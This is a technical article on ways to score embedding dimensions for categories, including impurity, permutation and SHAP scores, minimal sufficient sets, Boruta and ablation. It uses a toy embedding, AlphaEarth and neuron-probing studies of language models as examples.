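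Decision trees offer a different score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which Benavides-Martínez and colleagues use for AlphaEarth. The Gini impurity of a group of inputs is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of members of the category. It is 0 when the group contains only members or only non-members. A dimension's MDI is

Σ (N_t/N) × (impurity before the split − weighted average impurity after it),

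summed over the splits that use the dimension and then averaged over all trees in the forest. N_t is the number of inputs that reach the split and N is the total. A forest trained on all categories at once gives one MDI per dimension, so scores for single categories require a separate forest for each.

The starting impurity for lorries is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 0.375. A split on d4 removes all of it, so a tree that can split on any dimension assigns the entire score to d4. Random forests usually consider only a random subset of dimensions at each split. If that subset is a single dimension, redrawn whenever it cannot separate any items, the average shares of the total are as follows.

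| Dimensions available | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2, d3 and d4 | 14% | 14% | 25% | 47% |
| d1, d3 and d4 | 22% | – | 22% | 56% |

Adding d2, a copy of d1, reduces d1's share from 22% to 14% but raises the combined share of the two to 28%. d4's share falls because a random draw is now more likely to land on "animal". No category has changed, and a free choice of dimensions would still give d4 100%.

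MDI also favours dimensions that can be split at many points. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 observations with a random yes-or-no label and five predictors unrelated to it. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, MDI strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. Embedding dimensions are all numerical, so this bias should be smaller among them, but MDI could still favour a dimension with many distinct values over one that is mostly 0.

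Noise is a problem even when every dimension has the same number of possible splits. Trees choose splits that reduce impurity in the training data, and MDI then uses the same data to measure the reduction. No split can score below zero, so accidental patterns add up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that the expected total for irrelevant features is at most proportional to

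d × log(np)/m,

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, n the number of samples, p the number of features and m the minimum number of samples in a final group. Deep trees with small final groups therefore give noise the most credit. If every feature is noise and the trees grow until each group is pure, the scores still add up to the full initial impurity. Many programs rescale MDI to sum to 100%, which hides whether the forest can predict anything on new data.

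Li and colleagues reduced the bias by scoring splits on samples the tree had not used for training. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a different correction, which takes almost no extra time, but neither method removes the effect of near copies.

Permutation importance works with any classifier. The analyst shuffles one dimension's values among the inputs and measures how much the average error rises. If a classifier identifies lorries from d4 alone, shuffling d4 raises its error rate from 0 to 37.5%. If it uses d3 − d1, shuffling either d3 or d1 raises the error rate to 25%, and shuffling d4 has no effect. Both classifiers are perfect on the original data, so the score for d4 depends on which one the analyst trained.

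Shuffling also creates inputs that could not exist. An animal's d1 may end up next to a vehicle's d2, or a lorry's vector may lose its value for "large" but keep its value for "lorry". The classifier never saw such inputs in training, so its errors on them may not reflect how it uses real data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) analyses this problem. It also shows that, for linear regression with squared error, permutation importance is proportional to the square of the weight. If two identical copies share a weight equally, each gets a quarter of the original importance, and the two importances add up to half of it.

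Random forests can instead overstate a predictor's importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve predictors, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. One of the four had no effect on the outcome, but trees often split on it because it resembled predictors that did, so ordinary permutation importance overstated its role. The researchers proposed shuffling a predictor only among observations with similar values of related predictors.

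*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) presents newer methods with the same aim. One predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part left unexplained, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the original range. Such methods measure only the information that a dimension doesn't share with the others. In the toy embedding, the other three dimensions determine each of d1, d2 and d4 exactly, and d3 varies independently only among animals, where it makes no difference to whether an input is a lorry. All four dimensions therefore score 0 for lorries, although the embedding identifies lorries perfectly.

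Whether the ordinary score is biased depends on what the analyst wants to know. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* makes this point about genetics, where giving credit to a marker's neighbours can help locate the relevant variant. Similarly, someone looking for every dimension that carries information about lorries may want copies of a dimension to score well, while someone choosing which dimensions to store may not.

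SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), explain one prediction at a time. They come from Shapley's rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. For a dimension j out of n,

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of other dimensions and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the dimensions in S are known. In other words, φ_j is the average change in the prediction when j becomes known, over every order in which the dimensions could be revealed. The values for all dimensions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists two further properties: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

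The result depends on how v fills in the unknown dimensions. Suppose the classifier's score for "lorry" is d3 − d1, which is 1 for a lorry and 0 on average. If v fills in the unknown dimensions at random, regardless of the known ones, d1 and d3 get 0.5 credit each, and d2 and d4 get none. If v uses only values consistent with the known ones, d1 and d2 get 0.17 each, d3 gets 0.25 and d4 gets 0.42. d4 now gets the most credit even though the classifier never uses it, because knowing that d4 is 1 determines d1 and d3. The first method describes the classifier, but it relies on impossible combinations of values, as Borgonovo and colleagues point out. The second avoids those combinations, but its result describes the data as much as the classifier.

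Analysts commonly score a dimension's contribution to a whole category by averaging its absolute SHAP values over many inputs. Calculating these values exactly for 64 dimensions would involve 2⁶⁴ sets of dimensions, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways to approximate them, including sampling and shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### The comparison group and the missing sign

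Every one-versus-rest score also depends on what "the rest" contains. With equally common categories, d1 has an AUROC of 0.833 for cats. If horses make up 90% of the non-cats, it falls to 0.55, because most comparisons are ties. If lorries make up 90% instead, d4 appears to track cats, with a folded AUROC of 0.95, although it does not separate cats from horses or bicycles. An analyst can avoid this by comparing cats with each other category separately and averaging the results, which gives 0.833 for d1 and 0.667 for d4 in any sample.

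Most of these scores also lack a sign. Folded AUROC, the Bhattacharyya distance, MDI and permutation importance are the same whether a category has high or low values. In the toy embedding, cats and bicycles get the same score from d1 although they are at opposite ends of it. Someone who uses d1 to look for bicycles needs to know that low values indicate them. Reporting the direction separately solves this. Şenel and colleagues gave each distance a minus sign if the category's average was below that of the other words. Linear weights and SHAP values for single inputs already have signs, but analysts lose them when they rank dimensions by absolute value.

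### Turning scores into a verdict

The simplest way to decide whether a dimension is exclusive is to choose a cut-off and count the categories above it. For the toy embedding, the result depends heavily on the cut-off chosen.

| Cut-off for folded AUROC | d1, d2 and d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no category | exclusive to lorries |
| 0.8 | shared by all four | exclusive to lorries |
| 0.6 | shared by all four | shared by all four |

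At a threshold of 0.8, all four categories share d1 because folding counts the low end as well as the high end. Without folding, only cats and horses would pass.

Another method measures how concentrated a dimension's scores are across categories. The analyst subtracts the chance level from each category's score, divides each result by their total, and looks at the largest share. The entropy H = −Σ sₖ log₂ sₖ summarises all the shares sₖ, and 2ᴴ can serve as an effective number of categories. For d1, whose four shares are equal, 2ᴴ is 4.

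For d4, however, the effective number is about 3.5, even though d4 marks only lorries, because the leftover scores of the other three categories add up to as much as the lorry score. With eleven categories, the ten leftovers are each only 0.05 above chance, but together they still equal the lorry score, so the top share stays at 50% and the effective number rises to about 6.3. Entropy would therefore make a perfectly exclusive dimension look shared. A better check is to remove the top category and score the others again. Without lorries, d4 scores 0.5 (chance) for every remaining category. Without cats, d1 scores 1.0 for horses, so it still tracks something.

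Researchers have chosen cut-offs in different ways. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) takes the images that most strongly activate a neuron, weights their labels by the activation, and lists the classes whose weights are large enough. Because this method uses only the strongest activations, it can miss moderate responses to other classes. Goliakova and Langlois, in *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?*, ranked dimensions by logistic-regression weight, among other scores, and kept the top 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75%. They selected the set with the best accuracy on held-out words, and called a dimension stable only if it appeared in the best set in all five divisions of the data. A percentage cut-off by itself always selects some dimensions, even for a category the embedding does not represent.

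Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, combined several scores into one. They used a language model to write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of several linguistic properties, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. The two sentences differed in little else, which solved the problem of what to include in the rest. They then embedded the sentences with three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, and gave each dimension an Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score:

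EDI = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R.

The p-value comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether the dimension shifts consistently between the two sentences. M is the mutual information between the dimension and the sentence's place in the pair. R is the size of the dimension's logistic-regression weight if the dimension remains after repeated removal of the weakest dimensions, and 0 otherwise. The researchers rescaled all the parts to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

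They treated scores above 0.8 as high. In BERT, 13 dimensions scored above this threshold for negation, 18 for tense and more than 20 for polarity, which contrasts sentences such as "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam". The highest score for pairs of unrelated sentences was 0.37. But the highest score for synonyms was 0.875, although synonym pairs have no natural order for a dimension to track. Either the generated pairs had some accidental order, or a dimension can score above 0.8 without tracking a meaningful property. The score also gives heavy weight to the p-value, which is a concern because with 1,000 pairs even a very small shift can have a tiny p-value if it is consistent.

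The scores identified useful dimensions. For definiteness ("the bird" or "a bird"), a classifier using all 768 BERT dimensions was 94.5% accurate, while one using the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions was 54% accurate, close to chance. There was also substantial sharing between categories. The top 25 dimensions for negation were enough to classify polarity with 89.5% accuracy, which makes sense because both reverse a sentence's meaning. The top 25 for intensifiers such as "surprisingly" classified definiteness with 84% accuracy, although the connection between those two properties is less obvious. Karwa and Singh did not compare these results with those from 25 randomly chosen dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from dimensions that track both properties and how much from information spread throughout the embedding.

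Dimension 180 had a perfect EDI score of 1.0 for definiteness, the highest of any dimension for any property, but a classifier still needed the top 25 dimensions to reach 95% of the full embedding's accuracy.

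## How is a category's smallest sufficient set of dimensions found, and what does membership show?

A classifier often needs several dimensions to recognise a category, as the BERT classifier for definiteness did. A minimum subset is the smallest set of dimensions found that keeps a stated share of the full embedding's accuracy for one category. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues use these subsets to sort AlphaEarth's dimensions, classing a dimension as exclusive if it appears in only one category's subset and as shared if it appears in two or more.

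### The procedure

1. Train a one-versus-rest classifier on all the dimensions and record its accuracy on held-out inputs.
2. Rank the dimensions by a contribution score for that category.
3. Retrain the classifier on the top dimension alone, then on the top two, the top three and so on.
4. Stop when accuracy reaches the stated share of the figure from step 1. The dimensions in use at that point are the minimum subset.
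5. Repeat for every category, and count how many subsets each dimension belongs to.

To find the smallest sufficient set of AlphaEarth dimensions, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues rank the dimensions by mean decrease in impurity (MDI), retrain on the top 1 to 30, and require 98% of full performance. They chose 98% because they consider the last 2% to be within the error of the land-cover map that supplied their labels. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same steps in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* to study how language models represent grammar.

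Suppose a forest ranks the dimensions for cats in the toy embedding, and its trees always make the best available split and break ties at random. On average, d3 gets 56% of the total MDI, and d1 and d2 get 22% each. The top dimension, d3, cannot separate cats from bicycles on its own, but adding either d1 or d2 solves this. In a real forest, small random differences decide which of those two ranks second, so the procedure returns either {d1, d3} or {d2, d3}.

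The procedure does not always find the smallest possible set. For bicycles, d3 gets 33% and the other three dimensions get 22% each. If d4 happens to rank second, the top two dimensions do not separate bicycles from cats. The procedure then adds a third dimension, although d1 and d3 would have been enough.

### Several sets can be equally small

Most categories in the toy embedding have more than one smallest set.

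| Category | Smallest sets that identify it perfectly |
|---|---|
| cat | {d1, d3}, {d2, d3} |
| horse | {d1, d3}, {d2, d3}, {d3, d4} |
| bicycle | {d1, d3}, {d2, d3}, {d1, d4}, {d2, d4} |
| lorry | {d4} |

The procedure returns only one set for each category. Suppose it returns {d1, d3} for cats, {d2, d3} for horses, {d1, d3} for bicycles and {d4} for lorries. Then d2 is exclusive to horses, while cats and bicycles share d1, although d1 and d2 carry almost the same information. Cats and horses share d3, although its value is low for cats and high for horses. Lorries have the same high d3 value as horses, but d3 is not in their set because d4 is enough to identify them.

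Choosing one set from each row of the table gives 24 possible combinations, and the verdict on most dimensions depends on the choice.

| Dimension | Exclusive | Shared | In no set |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| d2 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| d3 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| d4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

Only d3 is classified the same way in every combination. d4 is the only dimension that separates a single category from all the others, but it is classified as exclusive in only a third of the combinations. In practice, a ranking would make some combinations more likely than others, but the analyst sees only one.

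An analyst can catch the mistake about d2 by testing each category's set on the other categories. The horses' set, {d2, d3}, also identifies cats and bicycles perfectly, so d2 is not specific to horses. For eleven categories, this check requires 110 extra classifiers.

### Searching for the best set

Searching every subset would not depend on a ranking, but 64 dimensions have 2⁶⁴ subsets, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that trained and tested a million classifiers a second would need more than 500,000 years. Searching only small sets is manageable, because 64 dimensions form 2,016 pairs and about 7.6 million sets of five, but there are about 3.3 trillion sets of twelve. If a ranking suggests that two dimensions are enough, an analyst can test every other pair to see whether any does as well.

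There is no general shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient set of dimensions. Peña and Nilsson proved this in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification* for features with a limited number of possible values. Adding a feature never makes the best possible classifier less accurate, but the subsets can otherwise rank in any order of accuracy. Testing some sets of a given size therefore cannot rule out the others.

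Greedy selection, a common compromise, adds whichever dimension helps most when combined with those already chosen, so it would not add d2 after d1. Choosing twelve of 64 dimensions this way takes 702 training runs. But a greedy search can miss dimensions that help only as a pair. In the earlier dealer example, a decision tree could use d1 and d3 together to predict perfectly what is for sale. A greedy search starts with d4 instead, because d4 alone gives 75% accuracy. Adding any one other dimension leaves accuracy at 75%, so a search that requires an improvement at each step stops there.

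For larger embeddings, even greedy selection is expensive. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, estimated that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would take about 38,400 training runs for each grammatical property. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to find out what information they hold, and intrinsic probing also asks which dimensions hold it. The researchers designed a probe that they needed to train only once per property. For each value v of the property, such as past or present tense, it fits a normal distribution to the whole embedding, with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ. To test a subset C, they keep only the entries of μᵥ and Σᵥ that belong to C:

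p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) × N(h_C; μᵥ,C, Σᵥ,C).

Here h_C is the part of the embedding in C, p(v) is how common the value v is, and N is the density of the normal distribution. This works because any subset of normally distributed coordinates is also normally distributed.

The researchers used the probe on grammatical properties in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions held most of the information the probe could find, compared with about 10 dimensions of fastText, an older model that gives each word a fixed embedding. The best two fastText dimensions removed about 31% of the uncertainty about a property, roughly twice as much as the best two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to about 5 percentage points. The probe can miss informative dimensions whose values are far from normally distributed, so these figures may partly reflect how well each embedding fits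 the probe's assumptions. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) avoided a full search differently, by treating the choice of dimensions as an unobserved variable.

An L1 penalty selects dimensions as the classifier trains. It adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the error, which pushes many weights to exactly 0. In the toy embedding, the penalty removes d2 only because d2 has a slightly smaller range than d1 and so needs a larger weight for the same effect. If the analyst first rescales both dimensions to the same spread, the penalty is the same for either one, so the choice is arbitrary. Durrani and colleagues added a penalty on squared weights, which tends to keep both dimensions in a pair like this.

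In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the number of dimensions directly by using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. They trained these probes to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For small k, they used an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better, but they first narrowed the candidates to neurons with large differences in average value. This step could drop a neuron that matters only in combination with others. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and trained again, going from 256 neurons down to one.

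### The smallest set and the full set of relevant dimensions

Even a perfect search for the smallest set leaves out dimensions that carry information about the category but add nothing to those already chosen. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) distinguish between finding the minimal-optimal set, which is the smallest set that allows the best possible classification, and finding the all-relevant set, which contains every strongly or weakly relevant feature, including redundant ones.

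In a simulation with ten features, five carried information about the category and the other five were noisier copies of them. The copies were relevant, but the best classifier did not use them. A linear classifier trained on only the five originals made fewer errors than one trained on all ten.

Nilsson and colleagues also proved that the minimal-optimal set is unique when noise makes every combination of feature values possible. The toy embedding does not meet this condition, because no input has a high d1 and a low d2. AlphaEarth's embeddings do not strictly meet it either, because each has unit length, so any 63 of its numbers determine the absolute value of the last.

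The minimal-optimal set is unique only if it must achieve the best possible accuracy. Suppose two dimensions are each 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. A classifier can label 98.7% of inputs correctly using either dimension alone, and 99.9% using their average. Both dimensions belong to the minimal-optimal set because using both is more accurate than using one. But an analyst who requires only 98% of the full accuracy needs just one dimension and can choose either.

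Someone who wants to know everything a dimension tracks needs the all-relevant set. Nilsson and colleagues give a similar example from biology. A search for the smallest predictive set may drop the genes that encode transcription factors, proteins that control other genes, because these proteins are often present in amounts too small to measure well. Yet many of them are involved in cancer. The all-relevant set is much harder to find because a feature may matter only in combination with one particular group of others, so in general the only certain method is to try every subset.

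Boruta, a widely used approximation described in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010), compares features with random noise. It copies every feature and shuffles each copy's values among the inputs, so any importance a copy receives is due to chance. It then trains a random forest on the originals and copies together. An original scores a hit if it is more important than the most important copy. After many rounds with new shuffles, Boruta accepts features with significantly more hits than chance would explain and rejects those with significantly fewer.

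On the Madelon data, Boruta accepted all twenty relevant features and rejected all 480 noise features. A search for the smallest set could have kept only the five original coordinates.

The all-relevant set may leave no dimension exclusive to one category. In the toy embedding, all four dimensions are relevant to all four categories, since even d4 carries a little information about cats. Smallest sets have the opposite drawback, because they can make near copies look exclusive.

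### The effect of the threshold

Durrani and colleagues measured how much the threshold matters. They ran their procedure on four language models, pooling the dimensions of all layers. They added dimensions in steps of 1% of the total until accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of the accuracy with all dimensions, then repeated the search with a limit of 2 points. The table compares BERT (9,984 dimensions in total) with a transformer version of ELMo (7,168).

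| Task | BERT, within 0.5 points | BERT, within 2 points | Transformer ELMo, within 0.5 points | Transformer ELMo, within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 250 | 430 | 215 |
| Type of meaning | 400 | 250 | 716 | 286 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 600 | 860 | 430 |
| Detailed syntactic role | 1,500 | 698 | 2,365 | 716 |

Loosening the error limit by 1.5 points removed more than half of BERT's dimensions for syntactic roles. With the strict limit, transformer ELMo appears to spread syntactic roles over far more dimensions than BERT, but with the looser limit, the numbers are almost equal. For parts of speech, the looser limit reverses which model uses more dimensions.

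A threshold on raw accuracy can also be too easy to meet. If a category makes up 10% of the sample, a classifier that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. If the full embedding reaches 92%, a threshold of 98% of that accuracy is 90.2%, so a set of dimensions can pass by improving on that classifier by only 0.2 percentage points. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a similar problem with Latin, where their probe was just over 65% accurate, about the same as always guessing the most common value. Requiring a share of the full embedding's improvement over such guessing avoids this problem.

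### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

High accuracy from the top-ranked dimensions does not show that the ranking is good. The classifier may be able to manage with almost any dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this by separating the two. They compared three ways of ranking the 768 dimensions of a multilingual version of BERT. One used the weights of a linear classifier, another used the normal-distribution probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, and the simplest added up the differences between the categories' averages:

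r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

where q(z) is the average embedding for category z and the sum runs over pairs of categories. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. They then gave all seven rankings to both the linear classifier and the normal-distribution probe, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

In almost half of the combinations, every normal ranking did better than the random one, which did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own preferred ranking. For small sets, the linear classifier also did better with the probe's ranking than with its own. Part of the probe's accuracy came from memorising each word's label, which is a strength of the classifier and not evidence about the ranking.

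The same concern applies to the AlphaEarth procedure, because each run uses the same type of tree-based classifier to rank the dimensions and to test the ranking. Repeating the test with a random order of the dimensions and a different classifier would show how much the ranking contributes.

Choosing dimensions by rank can give only slightly better accuracy than choosing them at random. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's dimensions and set the rest to 0 without retraining. For parts of speech, the top-ranked 20% gave 90% accuracy and a random 20% gave 28%. For syntactic roles, the figures were 75% and 71%.

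Different rankings agree on some dimensions. Two random selections of 100 dimensions from 768 would have about 13 in common, and three would have 1.7. In every combination that Antverg and Belinkov tested, all three rankings agreed on more dimensions than expected by chance. With the simplest ranking, the top 100 dimensions for number (singular or plural) in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, which is good evidence that these 70 track number in both languages.

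The researchers also tested whether the model uses the dimensions that a ranking selects. They changed the top-ranked dimensions inside the model and counted how often its predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed grammatically, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in an early layer, setting 50 dimensions to 0 never caused such a change, but moving the same dimensions towards the average for the other gender did so for 37% of words. The simplest ranking usually produced the most grammatical changes while altering the fewest dimensions, although it was usually the weakest of the three rankings for classification. A dimension can therefore help an outside classifier without being important to the model. Users of AlphaEarth cannot run this test because they have only the embeddings.

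### Measuring stability by resampling

The sample of inputs also affects which dimensions are selected. To measure this, an analyst can draw many random samples from the data, repeat the whole procedure on each, including the ranking and the choice of threshold, and record how often each dimension is selected. The analyst should measure the final accuracy on a separate set of inputs. Kursa and Rudnicki cite work in which feature selection produced a classifier that used only uninformative features but was 100% accurate on its training data.

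Across repeated samples from the toy embedding, the set for cats would include d3 every time and d1 and d2 about half the time each. If d1 and d2 were chosen independently, they would appear together in a quarter of the sets. They never do, which shows that they are substitutes. Requiring a dimension to appear in all five of five sets, as Goliakova and Langlois did, would hide this, because both d1 and d2 would fail about 94% of the time even though the classifier always needs one of them.

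The average overlap between sets is also useful if the analyst compares it with chance. Two random sets of 12 dimensions from 64 share 2.25 dimensions on average.

Random forests trained on the same data can give the same feature different scores. Kursa and Rudnicki ran Boruta on ozone pollution measurements, and it accepted nine features. The highest score of any shuffled copy of a feature, across all runs, was above the lowest scores of five of those nine, so a single forest could have ranked noise above a relevant feature.

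Benavides-Martínez and colleagues repeated their procedure more than 130,000 times in different places, so their results are much more informative than a single run. Their classification lists dimension A64 as exclusive to permanent water, but it was among the two highest-ranked dimensions in only about 14% of the water runs, compared with about 3% expected by chance. A64 is clearly associated with water, but in most places other dimensions ranked higher. The average number of dimensions needed can be stable even when the dimensions used change from place to place.

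### What a dimension in the set responds to

A dimension can be enough to identify a category in the test data and still respond to other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in a test against randomly chosen text. In a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity, and the rest came from section headings. Headings were too rare among the random examples to affect the test score.

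Precision and recall can help reveal what a dimension tracks. Precision is the share of inputs flagged by the classifier that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the classifier flags. If an analyst uses d1 alone to detect cats, recall is 100% but precision is only 50%, because d1 also flags every horse. This suggests that d1 tracks a broader category, here animals, or several unrelated ones. If the analyst uses d4 to detect vehicles, precision is 100% but recall is 50%, which suggests that d4 tracks a narrower category.

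A set with several members is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues give the example that a model might have a separate neuron for each sport, so a classifier would need all of them to recognise athletes in general. Only one of these neurons would be active for a typical athlete, which an analyst could check. But a category such as "living female footballer" might need one neuron for each part of the description, all active together. In both cases, every neuron has a clear meaning even though no single neuron identifies the category.

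The sets for different categories can also overlap little for more than one reason. Durrani and colleagues found that XLNet, another language model, used fewer dimensions per grammatical label than the other models but a similar number in total. They concluded that its dimensions were more exclusive to particular labels. They may be right, but redundancy could produce the same pattern if the ranking assigned different copies to different labels, as the toy procedure assigned d1 to cats and d2 to horses.

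Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeated pruning to find redundant neurons, in which the analyst removes the selected neurons and searches again. Removing one at a time is safer than removing the whole set. If the analyst removes both d1 and d3, no classifier can fully identify cats, so the search fails. If the analyst removes only d1, the search finds {d2, d3}, which shows that d2 can replace d1.

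## What happens when a dimension is removed?

Another way to tie a dimension to a category is to remove the dimension and see which categories a classifier then gets wrong. The analyst measures the classifier's accuracy on each category, gives every input the same value in one dimension, usually 0 or the dimension's average, and measures again. The damage to category c from losing dimension j is

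D(c, j) = A(c) − A₋ⱼ(c),

where A(c) is the share of c's members that the classifier labels correctly with all dimensions, and A₋ⱼ(c) is the share it labels correctly without j. Repeating this for every dimension gives a damage table, with a row for each category and a column for each dimension. A dimension that is exclusive by this test harms one row only. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) builds such a table for a language model by switching off one unit at a time and recording the change in accuracy on each of a series of grammar tests.

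### Three ways to remove a dimension

Suppose a sample from the toy embedding contains 35 cats, 25 horses, 30 bicycles and 10 lorries. The classifier uses the same fixed rule as earlier. It predicts lorry if d4 is high, otherwise bicycle if d1 is low, otherwise horse if d3 is high and cat if it is low. Any value above 0.5 counts as high. The table lists the categories whose accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

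| Dimension | Set to 0 | Set to its average | Deleted, and the classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | cat, horse | bicycle | none |
| d2 | none | none | none |
| d3 | horse | horse | horse |
| d4 | lorry | lorry | none |

The value that replaces d1 determines which rows the rule misclassifies. Replacing d1 with 0 makes the rule classify cats and horses as bicycles, as before. The average of d1 is 0.6, which counts as high, so using the average makes the rule classify bicycles as cats instead.

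In a linear classifier that scores a category as b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, replacing xⱼ with a constant k changes an input's score by wⱼ(k − xⱼ). When k is the average μⱼ, the mean score stays the same and the classifier loses only the information about how inputs differ in xⱼ. When k is 0, every score also shifts by −wⱼμⱼ, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off, so some of the damage comes from the shift rather than the lost information.

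Whether setting a dimension to 0 does more damage than setting it to its average depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage in networks that classify small photographs, probably because a ReLU leaves many units at 0 for most images, making 0 a more normal value for them than the average. In transformers, researchers usually expect zeros to do more damage, because later layers may never have received a 0 from that part of the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) confirmed this, finding that more of the model had to be left intact to keep its performance when the removed parts were set to 0. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing a value with one from another input, or with whichever constant does the least damage.

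Retraining avoids having to choose a replacement value. The analyst deletes the dimension from every input, fits a new classifier to the remaining dimensions and compares the two accuracies. The difference shows what the other dimensions cannot replace, whereas removal without retraining shows what one particular classifier relies on. If the original classifier relied on d1, the retrained one uses d2 instead and loses no accuracy. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) recommends retraining because it measures how much performance drops when a feature is entirely absent and avoids testing a model on impossible inputs, although it takes more computing time.

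If d1 and d2 are copies, deleting only one of them and retraining the classifier does no harm, because the classifier can use the other. The test therefore doesn't show that the classifier needs one of the two. An analyst who suspects that several dimensions are near copies should also delete them as a group.

In the toy table, d3 appears exclusive to horses under all three methods. With retraining, it appears so only because cats outnumber horses in the sample. The retrained classifier labels 60 animals as cats, but 25 of them are horses, so counting false alarms as well as missed members shows that removing d3 affects cats too.

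### Removal from a published embedding

Removing a unit inside a complete network changes the input to all the later layers, so any loss of performance is evidence about how the network works. An embedding published as data has no later layers. If someone sets dimension A64 of the AlphaEarth data to 0, only the input to their own classifier changes. A fall in accuracy for water shows that this classifier relied on A64, but not that Google's model used A64 to represent water. Testing whether Google's model did so would require removing A64 before the decoders that reconstruct satellite images and seeing which reconstructions got worse.

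Retraining does not get around this limit. *RouteAlign* (2026), a system that chooses which language model should handle a request, follows the usual practice of deleting groups of features and refitting a linear model while leaving the encoder fixed. The researchers note that refitting lets the other features compensate, so the result measures only what the deleted features add to those that remain. For AlphaEarth, a damage table with retraining describes how replaceable each dimension is for a given set of labels and type of classifier.

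Setting a dimension to 0 also breaks AlphaEarth's rule that every embedding has length 1. Removing a typical coordinate of 0.125 reduces the length only to 0.992, but removing a coordinate of 0.5 reduces it to 0.866. A classifier trained on the original data was not trained on these shorter embeddings.

### Do networks need class-selective units?

Much of the evidence on removing dimensions comes from a dispute about image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with a high class selectivity index matter more than others by setting units to 0 and measuring how much the error on test images increased. They did this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (a large photograph collection).

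Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of how the network works.

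Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the damage to each class separately. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing another unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

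The two sets of results are compatible because every class had the same number of test images, which makes the overall loss the average of the losses by class. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy by half a point in every class would look more important by overall accuracy, although no class depended on it much. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same network, removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy in the worst-affected class more. Small gains in other classes also offset some of the losses.

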